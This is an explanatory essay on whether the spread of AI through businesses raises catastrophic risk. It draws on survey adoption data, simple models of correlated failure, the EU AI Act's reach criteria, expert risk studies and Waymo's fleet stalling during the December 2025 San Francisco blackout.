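# Does the spread of AI through the economy raise catastrophic risk?

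## What economic diffusion is and how it could change risk

The economic diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is its spread into everyday use by firms and public services. An insurer that starts sorting claims with a machine-learning system adds to diffusion, and so does a town council that drafts its letters with a chatbot. A better model adds to diffusion only once somebody outside the laboratory that trained it puts it to work. Economists make the same distinction for every technology. *Insights from the UK innovation diffusion and adoption survey* (2025), a British government document, separates creating a technology from later making it available to businesses and getting them to use it. Diffusion can take decades. The first industrial robot, Unimate, went into service in 1961. Sixty years later, 12 percent of American manufacturing establishments used robots, according to an essay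 by Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation.

Diffusion is the combined result of many deployments, each of which puts a particular AI system to work on real tasks. It is distinct from gains in capability, since a laboratory can train a far stronger model that nobody outside it uses, and a mediocre model can end up in a million offices. It is also distinct from the spread of dangerous models to attackers. A terrorist group needs only one copy of a model that can help design a pathogen, and getting it would not change any adoption statistic. These processes do reinforce one another, because firms buy more AI when it improves and each new deployment gives intruders another system to break into. But an argument that AI is growing more dangerous because it is growing more capable does not by itself show that diffusion adds to the danger.

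Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the lasting collapse of essential services, or a permanent loss of human control. AI accidents can therefore become more common without catastrophic risk rising. For example, a faulty scheduling system that strands one airline's passengers for a weekend may cause hundreds of millions of dollars in losses, but that is far less harm than a catastrophe would cause.

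If diffusion matters for catastrophe, it probably matters as a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes a harm more likely or worse without being enough to cause it. Drought is a risk factor for forest fires because it helps them spread, even though it doesn't start them. Similarly, wide use of chatbots by companies doesn't kill anyone by itself, but it might change what happens when something else goes wrong. The EU AI Act comes close to this view by counting wide use of a model as a source of risk.

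### How far AI has spread by late 2026

The most frequently updated measure of AI use by businesses comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 of them every two weeks. In the first half of November 2025, 17.3 percent of US firms with employees had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share was 24.6 percent for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page where the consultancy Kent Applied tracks the series.

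Older Census figures are much lower, mostly because the Bureau used to ask a narrower question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". Willison (2026) gives the exact wording of the change in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. By Goldschlag's account, the old question gave 10 percent in September 2025 and the new one gave 17.3 percent two months later. Treating the two series as one would make the change in wording look like a boom in AI use. In October 2026 an executive order led to another rewording, and firms now answer a question about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. The first two results under the new label were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the label seems to have made little difference.

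Large firms use AI more than small ones. Averaging the six surveys up to early October 2026, Willison found that 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 33.5 percent of those with 100 to 249 and 23.3 percent of those with one to four. Use also varies widely by sector. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in early May 2026, when the national rate was 19.8 percent, the rate was 39.7 percent in the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and around 14 percent in retail.

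Manufacturing needs a closer look because a machine that presses metal or mixes chemicals can hurt people in ways that a marketing tool cannot. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Board, reports that manufacturers' rate of AI use rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 percent, when the Census question widened, which implies a rise from just under 5 percent to about 12 percent. The rate in professional services, where the question change mattered least, rose by 47 percent. Some of the manufacturers' increase may be real growth over the intervening weeks, but most manufacturers with AI probably use it in the office and not on the production line.

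Other evidence supports this. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey and found that firms are least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing, and most likely to use it in sales and marketing. The share of manufacturers using AI had reached 13.9 percent by February 2026, according to *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, by the software vendor Digit. The growth figure in that title is best ignored, because Digit calculated it by joining the two incompatible series. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* has detailed data on AI in factory processes, but only for 2017 and 2021. Manufacturers that adopted industrial AI in those years lost productivity and profit in the short run, which may help explain why so few others have adopted it.

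In a household survey that Allen cites, the share of workers using generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like on request) at work grew faster in manufacturing than in the other large industries Allen compared. It rose 14.5 percentage points in the year to November 2025, which implies that around 40 percent of manufacturing workers were using generative AI by then, presumably for the same writing and searching that office workers do.

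AI adoption has grown faster in Britain. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), published on 29 October, is based on 3,503 telephone interviews conducted from January to April. It found that 32 percent of businesses used AI, double the 16 percent of a year earlier, and that 52 percent of larger firms did (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). Use was highest among information and communication firms, at 61 percent, followed by real estate firms, at 45 percent. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, reported similar figures in June 2026: around 35 percent of businesses with ten or more employees and 49 percent of those with 250 or more.

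Company executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, surveyed senior managers at nearly 6,000 firms between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69 percent of the firms used AI, with 78 percent in the United States, 71 in Britain, 65 in Germany and 59 in Australia. Payment records give a figure in between. Among businesses in the data of Ramp, a US company that handles corporate spending, 55.9 percent paid for an AI product in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports this figure alongside the Census and other estimates.

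### Why the figures differ

For one country, in roughly the same three months, the share of "users" runs from 18 to 78 percent.

| US survey, November 2025 to January 2026 | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey of firms | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey of individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
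| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Firms in the sample using any listed kind of AI | 69% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses any listed kind of AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the largest cause of the difference between estimates of AI use is whether they count all firms equally or weight them by employment. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. Only 0.9 percent have 250 or more, but those firms employ 56 percent of workers. A plain count therefore mostly reflects small businesses, while an estimate weighted by employment mostly reflects big companies, which use AI more.

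That explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting the Census Bureau's survey by employment raises its figure only to 32 percent, which is still 46 points below the executives' 78 percent. The wording of the questions probably accounts for a good part of the rest. The Atlanta Fed, which runs the US portion of the NBER survey, shows executives a list that includes image processing and visual content creation, and counts a firm as a user if it ticks a single item. The Census Bureau asks a yes-or-no question about the past two weeks. It originally designed that question to catch only substantial use, and Allen suspects that regular respondents still read it that way. About one in ten of them answer that they do not know. Executives may also feel some pressure to look up to date. The Census survey has a response rate of around 10 percent, so the firms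 that reply may differ from those that do not.

Payment data don't depend on what people choose to report, but they have other problems. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, points out that Ramp's index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses. In Ramp's data, manufacturing ranks third of seven industries in AI use, behind information and finance but ahead of health care. But in the Census Bureau's data, health care is above the national average and manufacturing is below it.

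All of these measures are rising, so AI is clearly spreading through the economy. How far it has spread depends on the definition, and no available definition is quite right for assessing risk.

### What "using AI" leaves out

In these surveys, a firm whose sales team writes emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that lets an AI system adjust the temperature of a chemical reactor. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that their figures show whether firms use AI but not how intensively they use it.

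The available survey data suggest that most use is shallow. In the NBER survey, 41 percent of firms generate text with AI, while 9 percent use it in robotics and 3 percent in autonomous vehicles. The executives surveyed use AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and more than nine in ten report that it has had no effect on employment at their firms. Among American adopters, 57 percent use AI in three or fewer business functions, and two-thirds use it only to help people with tasks, without handing any over to it. Only 14 percent of British businesses consider AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

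A small group of businesses also spends far more on AI than the averages suggest. The top 1 percent of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July 2026, more than 600 times what the typical company spent, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). This implies that the typical company spent at most about $12 per employee.

AI agents are systems that take actions with software tools over many steps, with little human input, so they can keep running through the weekend. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that the amount of text businesses process with AI falls sharply at weekends, just as ordinary card spending does. This is good evidence that most business use still follows human working hours. But a few hundred agents running day and night at utilities or banks would be too small a share of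 the total to detect, and they might be the ones that matter for catastrophic risk.

A count of firms using AI gives a national grid operator and a florist equal weight. Better measures of exposure would record what an AI system can change without a person's approval, how many other organisations depend on the firm that runs it, and how many of those organisations rely on the same underlying model.

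### How more deployment could matter

The spread of AI could raise risk simply by adding more systems that can fail. Each deployment has its own data, settings and local conditions, and among many thousands of them, some will meet conditions that no developer tested. How much this matters depends on the worst harm that one system can do. A million systems that read invoices create many opportunities for error, but a misread invoice won't cause mass deaths. The change in risk also depends on what the AI replaces. If it takes over from an exhausted dispatcher or a program that nobody has maintained since the 1990s, the total number of failures may fall even though AI now causes some of them.

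More deployment also creates more routes by which a failure or an attacker can reach something important. Suppose a hospital uses one AI system to read incoming mail and another to order drugs. If the systems are separate, a forged letter can only disrupt the handling of mail, but if they are connected, it could also alter the pharmacy's stock. A cascade occurs when a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. Opportunities for cascades can grow faster than the number of systems, because ten systems make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950. No organisation connects every pair, but few keep a complete record of the pairs they have connected, so defenders may overlook a connection that an attacker can use.

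Dependence develops more slowly and is harder to see. A firm that bought an AI tool last month can switch it off and go back to its old routine. Five years later, the people who knew that routine have left, and the firm has cut its staff to match what the AI handles. The tool may also have become more reliable, which is usually why a firm lets its fallback lapse. A failure is then less likely, but it would do more damage and take longer to recover from. Of the three mechanisms, dependence bears most directly on the lasting collapse of essential services, since a service that can return to manual work within a day does not collapse for long. People who expect a gradual transition argue that slow adoption might give firms time to keep their fallbacks in working order. Among the adoption statistics, the British finding on critical importance comes closest to measuring dependence, and it is low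 for now.

### Independent and shared failures

Two invented examples show why having more failures is different from having a larger failure. Their numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for real AI systems.

Suppose first that each system has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe failure in any year, and that the systems fail independently, so that one failure makes no other more likely. Write p for that chance. A given system gets through the year with probability 1 − p, and all n systems get through it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one severe failure is therefore:

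1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each AI system has a one in a million chance of failing in a given year, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 systems fails that year is about 1 percent. With a million systems it is about 63 percent, although no individual system has become worse. To bring that back down to 1 percent, engineers would have to make each system about a hundred times safer, with a yearly chance of failure near one in a hundred million.

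An early record without accidents, from a small number of systems, would not settle whether they had managed it. Suppose 10,000 systems run for a year without a severe failure. A standard rule of thumb in statistics is that after n trials without an event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). Here that is 3 in 10,000, or 300 times the rate assumed above. At that rate, a million systems would produce about 300 severe failures a year.

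Whether this adds to catastrophic risk depends on how severe a single failure could be. If one failure could kill a hundred thousand people, adding systems raises catastrophic risk almost in proportion to their number, as long as the total chance remains small. If one failure kills three people, a million systems cause about one such accident a year, a recurring harm that does not grow into a catastrophe.

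The other example concerns systems that fail together. If 10,000 systems each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, about 100 will fail each year, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. The chance that all of them fail in the same year is 1 in 10^20,000, which is effectively zero.

If every failure instead has the same cause, such as a flaw in a software update that all 10,000 systems install, each system still has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the expected number of failures is still 100 a year. But on average, 99 years out of 100 have no failures, and in the other year all 10,000 systems fail at once. Engineers use the term "correlated failure" for many systems failing at the same time from a shared cause.

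The two worlds have the same average number of failures but very different worst cases. A hundred failures spread over a year is about two a week, which repair crews and spare capacity can absorb. If 10,000 failures happen on one morning, the crews are overwhelmed, and neighbours who would have lent spares need them themselves. Once there are more failures than people can repair, harm grows faster than the number of failures.

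Real technologies usually fall between the extremes, and even a small amount of shared risk can have a large effect. Suppose nine-tenths of each system's risk is its own and one-tenth comes from a common cause. A typical year then has about 90 failures, much like the independent case, but about once in a thousand years all 10,000 systems fail together.

Diffusion can push an economy towards either pattern. If firms buy many different AI systems from many suppliers, more deployment mostly means more independent failures. If they build on the same few general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and sit inside many products, the result is a monoculture, in which many organisations depend on one model or on very similar ones. None of the adoption surveys distinguishes between the two. Accident records can also make the arrangement with the greater risk of catastrophe look safer.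 In the fully shared case, there is a 90 percent chance of no failures in ten years, while the independent systems would have failed about a thousand times. Counting incidents in cars, banks or power stations therefore cannot show whether diffusion is adding frequent small harms or making a very large one more likely.

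## The EU AI Act, which counts wide use as a source of risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, links legal duties to how widely AI is used. Its strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Companies that provide these models must meet the duties that apply to every general-purpose model and also assess and reduce the dangers their models pose.

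The Act defines systemic risk differently from the usual meaning, which is the risk that a failure spreads through connected institutions. Under Article 3, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, can spread at scale through the companies that build on them, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach (how widely people and businesses use them) or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

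*Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, explicitly links use to danger: "Systemic risks should be understood to increase with model capabilities and model reach". Recitals give the reasons for a law and guide courts in reading it, but they create no duties. The lawmakers offered no evidence here that risk rises with reach, and they did not specify how fast it rises. The harms they listed include discriminatory content, weapons development, disruption of critical sectors, and a chain reaction that affects an entire city.

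The Act is not quite consistent about whether wide reach alone is enough for a model to count as a systemic risk. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that comes from high-impact capabilities, which seems to exclude a popular but mediocre model. Recital 111 would include that model, because it treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.

### Training compute and business users

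Under *Article 51*, a model has systemic-risk status if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, as the accountancy firm EY (2025) notes.

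For the second route, the Commission has to weigh seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five describe the model: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its benchmark results, including how autonomously it works and what tools it can use. The other two describe its use. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market due to its reach, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The other is the number of registered end-users, which has no threshold.

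| | Training compute | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| What the law then presumes | High-impact capabilities | High impact on the internal market |
| Who has to act | The provider, which must notify the Commission within two weeks | The Commission, which must decide to designate the model |
| How a provider can object | By arguing that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute | By asking for a reassessment, at the earliest six months after the decision |

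The procedures in the table come from *Article 52* and make compute a much stronger trigger than reach. A provider that crosses the compute threshold has systemic-risk status unless it can persuade the Commission otherwise, while a provider with 10,000 business customers has no new duties until the Commission acts. A developer can also know its training compute before anyone uses the model, but reach becomes measurable only after the model has spread, when some customers may already depend on it.

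The most popular models probably also took the most compute to train, so the reach criterion adds little for them. It would matter most for a weaker model, trained with less compute, that thousands of firms had built into their products.

By early December 2026, there was no sign in public sources that the Commission had designated any model because of its reach, or had published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. This is only weak evidence that it had done neither, since it could have acted without attracting much attention.

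The Commission has also had little time to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which it gained on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can now demand documents, examine models, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that summer, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of the new powers concerned incidents at AI laboratories.

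Wide use has already brought new duties for one AI product, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot designated under the DSA. The EU designated it because it had more than 45 million users there, according to *EU designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox for enhanced Digital Services Act scrutiny* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter post that ChatGPT wrote. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. The duties cover areas such as illegal content, elections and the protection of minors. They apply to ChatGPT as a service, so they don't extend to a bank or a factory that builds its own tool on the same model.

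### Turning reach into a number

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines how regulators could measure reach. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but outside experts wrote it and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model. That includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose programs send requests to the model, but not people who read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues argue that counting such indirect exposure would put every internet user within reach of the major models and make the measure useless.

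Their basic metric is the number of users who send a model more than N requests in a period T, which would probably be a month. N should be above one, so that people who try a model once don't count, but low enough to include casual users. For each model, a provider would report up to three figures:

- registered users of a chatbot or similar interface
- internet addresses, as a stand-in for users who don't register
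- users of the API (application programming interface), the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to the model.

The API figure can be far too low, because one API user may be a company whose own app has a million customers. The paper proposes that such a company report its users as well. Suppose a model has 3 million chatbot users and 2,000 API users, one of which runs a homework app for 800,000 pupils. The total is 3,002,000 without the app's report and 3,802,000 with it. This method counts some people twice, such as those who use both the chatbot and the app, but the paper predicts that the effect will be negligible.

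They reject download counts, search volumes and news coverage, which are easier to collect but show how popular a model is, not how many people use it in a given month. They also reject surveys, because the Act applies to particular models, while most people know only the name of the product and may not notice when its maker changes the model behind it. The business surveys that track AI adoption have the same limitation, so they could not show whether a model had met the reach criterion.

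The proposal has two thresholds. A provider would start reporting once it had some thousands of users across all its general-purpose models, which the authors expect would bring in hundreds of providers. The regulator would then add up each model's users across providers, and might treat reach as relevant to systemic risk only when the total was in the millions. These figures are rough because nobody has the data to make them more precise. The authors suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing the thresholds, and they leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

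Their trigger is hard to compare with Annex XIII's threshold of 10,000 business users, since one business user might be a sole trader or a company with 100,000 employees. They also warn that a criterion based only on reach could draw attention away from the most capable models. Applying a reach criterion would require staff who understand social effects as well as security, which is a constraint for a unit of 36 people.

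### Small biases and many users

Röttger and colleagues are concerned about a gradual danger. People increasingly get information from chatbots, and a model may present some facts more readily than others or frame a question in a particular way. Each conversation has a small effect, but a widely used model repeats the same bias across millions of conversations. Their examples, none of which requires an advanced model, include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation, one that puts gender stereotypes into stories, one that favours American cultural norms, and one that misleads people about climate change.

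The use of one model matters more than the use of AI in general, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model sways one in every thousand of its users on some political issue. With 100 million users, it moves 100,000 people in the same direction. If those users were instead divided equally among 100 models, each swaying one in a thousand but equally likely to sway them either way, most of the effects would cancel out, and the typical net shift would be about 10,000 people. The effects of real models would probably cancel less, because developers train them on similar data.

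The authors conclude that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", and that its risks are therefore probably less severe than those of frontier capabilities. They also think reach is "almost certainly" causing harm already. Both are judgements, since the study did not measure changes in users' beliefs.

The judgement about catastrophe is convincing for bias. A slanted answer can mislead people and perhaps tip a close election, but the harm grows roughly in line with the number of users, and there is no obvious point at which it turns into mass death or the collapse of essential services. However, the analysis covers only what happens when many people use one model in ordinary ways. It leaves out a fault that makes every copy of the model fail on the same day, and an attacker who finds one trick that works against all of them. Reach does not create the initial danger in either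 case, but it determines how many organisations are affected, so it could still be a risk factor for catastrophe.

It is also unclear how much systemic-risk status would reduce bias. The authors compared their threat model with the third draft of the Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet their duties under the Act. The four main risks in that draft all concerned frontier capabilities, while discrimination and risks to democracy appeared only as further risks to consider. A provider that gained the status because of its model's popularity would have to protect the model from theft, which would not reduce bias. But it would also have to write risk reports, which the authors think could include tests for bias.

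### What a user count misses

Röttger and colleagues accept that a model may pose systemic risk when organisations deploy it in critical settings such as infrastructure, health care and finance, but they explicitly leave this danger out of their study. They describe it as an "alternative conception" of reach, based on where and how people use a model, and their metric cannot detect it.

Suppose 20 electricity grid operators adopt the same model, and 30 control-room engineers at each use it to plan how power flows. If the operators run the model on their own servers, each is a provider with 30 users, far below the reporting threshold. If one company supplied them all and had no other customers, it would still have only 600 users, and the regulator might never learn of the model. Yet tens of millions of people could depend on those grids, and they don't count as users because their exposure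 is indirect. A model that 5 million people use to write birthday poems, by contrast, would exceed a threshold in the millions.

AI agents make the mismatch worse. An agent that makes a million decisions a month through one API account counts as one user, the same as a student who asks a few questions. A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because it would also cover many harmless services for each dangerous one.

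The underlying difficulty can be put in symbols. Let deployment i have uᵢ users, a probability pᵢ of severe failure, and harm hᵢ if it does fail. A user count measures the first of these sums, while the expected harm is the second:

reach = Σ uᵢ  expected harm = Σ pᵢhᵢ

The first sum is a good guide to the second only if pᵢhᵢ is roughly proportional to uᵢ, so that each additional user adds a similar amount of expected harm. That is plausible for biased answers, but it fails when 30 people control something that millions depend on. Even the second sum doesn't distinguish independent failures from correlated ones.

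The business-user test in Annex XIII is little better, because the 20 grid operators would count as only 20 of the required 10,000 businesses. The Commission can still designate a model for other reasons, such as its autonomy or the tools it can use, but none of the annex's seven criteria concerns the settings in which customers use the model. Article 52 allows the Commission to add such a criterion by amending Annex XIII, without a new law.

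The Act's separate chapter on high-risk AI systems places duties on the companies that supply and deploy them. This chapter does take account of what a system is for, but its duties apply to each system separately, so 20 operators could each comply without anyone noticing that they all relied on the same model.

### Other classifications of the risks of wide use

Researchers disagree about which risks count as risks of wide use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its chapter on systemic risks covers only effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. Help with building a biological weapon can be a systemic risk under the EU Act, but the report classes it as malicious use. The report leaves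 out bias, the main concern of the Joint Research Centre study, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The evidence on jobs was mixed when the review appeared in February 2026. Demand had fallen for work that AI can easily replace, such as translation, and risen for complementary skills such as machine-learning programming, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Newer research had found no significant effect on total employment. The review's material on human autonomy is more relevant to catastrophe. Computer Weekly reported that reliance on AI tools can weaken memory and critical thinking and encourage automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. Both effects would deepen firms' dependence on AI by making their workers less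 able to take over if it failed. The chapter has no section on many organisations failing together.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, do raise that possibility in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They argue that regulators and developers rely too heavily on testing each model before its release, because a model can become more capable afterwards, for example when a user gives it better tools or lets it use more computing power on each answer. In one case they cite, extra computing power allowed a small open model to match OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Training compute doesn't reflect such gains, which weakens the case for a threshold based on it.

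Goemans and colleagues use the term "diffusion effects" for the combined results of wide AI deployment and interactions between AI systems. Their examples are monoculture, where a subtle flaw in a dominant model appears everywhere, and cascades among AI agents in connected systems such as financial markets. They add that many systems together may have a "collective capability" that nobody could predict by testing one of them.

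A cascade differs from the mechanism in the Joint Research Centre study, where the total harm is the sum of small harms to many users. In a cascade, the harm depends on how the systems are connected, so two economies with the same number of users could face very different dangers. Testing a single model or counting its users won't reveal those connections, so the authors want rules for the organisations that deploy AI and for the agents themselves, such as limits on what an agent can access and an ID that shows whose agent it is.

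Their argument about diffusion is brief, and they present diffusion as a problem that may emerge in the coming years. They don't estimate how likely a cascade is, and they acknowledge that it is hard to establish even the current level of diffusion effects, let alone forecast them. They also consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what any system built on it can do, so the model would remain the best place to intervene. They respond that model-level rules are still necessary but need to be supplemented. This response is sound for diffusion, because even a well-tested model can be part of a badly connected system.

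*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) does give numbers, though they are expert opinions. They come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing anonymous responses from the others. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and involved 272 AI experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

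If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Their average estimate was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, neither of which requires wide use. Some risks that depend more on wide use also rated highly. The average was 18.0 percent for the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI, and 12.8 percent for false information that AI systems spread by accident, which ranked fifth of the 24 for average severity. The experts still gave inequality and unemployment an 11 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

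The figure for false information seems to contradict Röttger and colleagues, who include misinformation among the risks of reach that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement may come from definitions. In the Delphi study, an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in financial losses. If bad advice from chatbots cost a billion people just over $100 each, that would meet the financial test without killing anyone or shutting down any essential service. A high score on this scale can therefore reflect a very large number of small harms.

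The percentages may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most.

Overreliance on AI, the risk closest to dependence, ranked eighth when the experts chose their top three concerns but only 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed something that mattered to the experts, or that a familiar risk came to mind more easily. Another possibility is that overreliance does most of its damage by making other failures worse, which scoring each risk separately would not capture. One expert made a similar point about interacting AI agents, calling them "more a catalyst of other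 risks" than a risk of their own. Another feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of agents that nobody could switch them off to find a fault.

The experts also rated how vulnerable different parts of the economy were, and information, finance and national security scored highest. A category that combined manufacturing with agriculture, mining and construction scored lower, and Saeri and colleagues describe it as one of the sectors where AI is less widespread. But the categories were too broad to show how vulnerable the experts thought a power grid was, because utilities were grouped with shops, warehouses and transport.

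## Driverless cars that all run the same software

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is the best-measured case of AI spreading through a physical industry. It had about 4,488 cars in November 2026, according to recall figures in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It carries passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas. In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 rides in California, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The company reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

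Every Waymo car runs one of two generations of the same driving system. When the software can't determine what to do, it can send a question to remote-assistance staff. Both the shared software and the shared remote assistance have caused several cars to fail at the same time.

### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 percent fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had just over 1,000. There were 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, with three where human drivers would have been expected to have 58.

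The human rate comes from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. Waymo's analysts leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that police never hear about. This adjustment is the easiest to dispute, because it applies a national estimate to a few cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 percent fewer.

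Other limits are harder to quantify. The human average includes drivers who are drunk or exhausted and drivers of old cars without modern safety features, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo would do against a sober driver in a new car. The analysts also couldn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

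The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had, although Waymo's rate was higher in Austin. That study covers earlier years and a broader class of crash, so the two percentages don't conflict. The safety gain on city streets looks real and large.

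This safety gain is in crashes that cars have one at a time. Miles driven are the right measure of experience for those crashes, but a poor one for failures that the whole fleet shares. An ordinary week of driving by thousands of cars on the same software is closer to one trial of that software than to thousands. The better measure for shared failures is the number of software releases, blackouts and floods the fleet has been through, which is far smaller than the number of miles. After 50 releases without a fleet-wide crash, for example, the true rate of such crashes could still plausibly be as high as 6 percent per release.

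### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the car sometimes waits for a remote-assistance worker to confirm that it can cross. The company introduced this check as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the check had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

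Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars coped. At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and reopened it the next day, except where the power was still off.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. The cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals.

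SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be a count of stops, since only 829 cars were there. It also reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. The cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. This was a small cascade, in which the power cut stalled cars that then got in the way of people trying to deal with it.

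The shared cause was a queue for human help. In an invented example, 800 cars each send a request every 100 minutes, and 20 staff can each answer one request a minute. Eight requests arrive per minute, so hardly any car waits. In a blackout, each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes. Requests now arrive at 40 per minute, twice what the staff can handle, and the queue grows until 400 cars are standing still. The other 400 then send 20 requests a minute, which the staff can keep up with, so the queue stops growing and each stopped car waits about 20 minutes.

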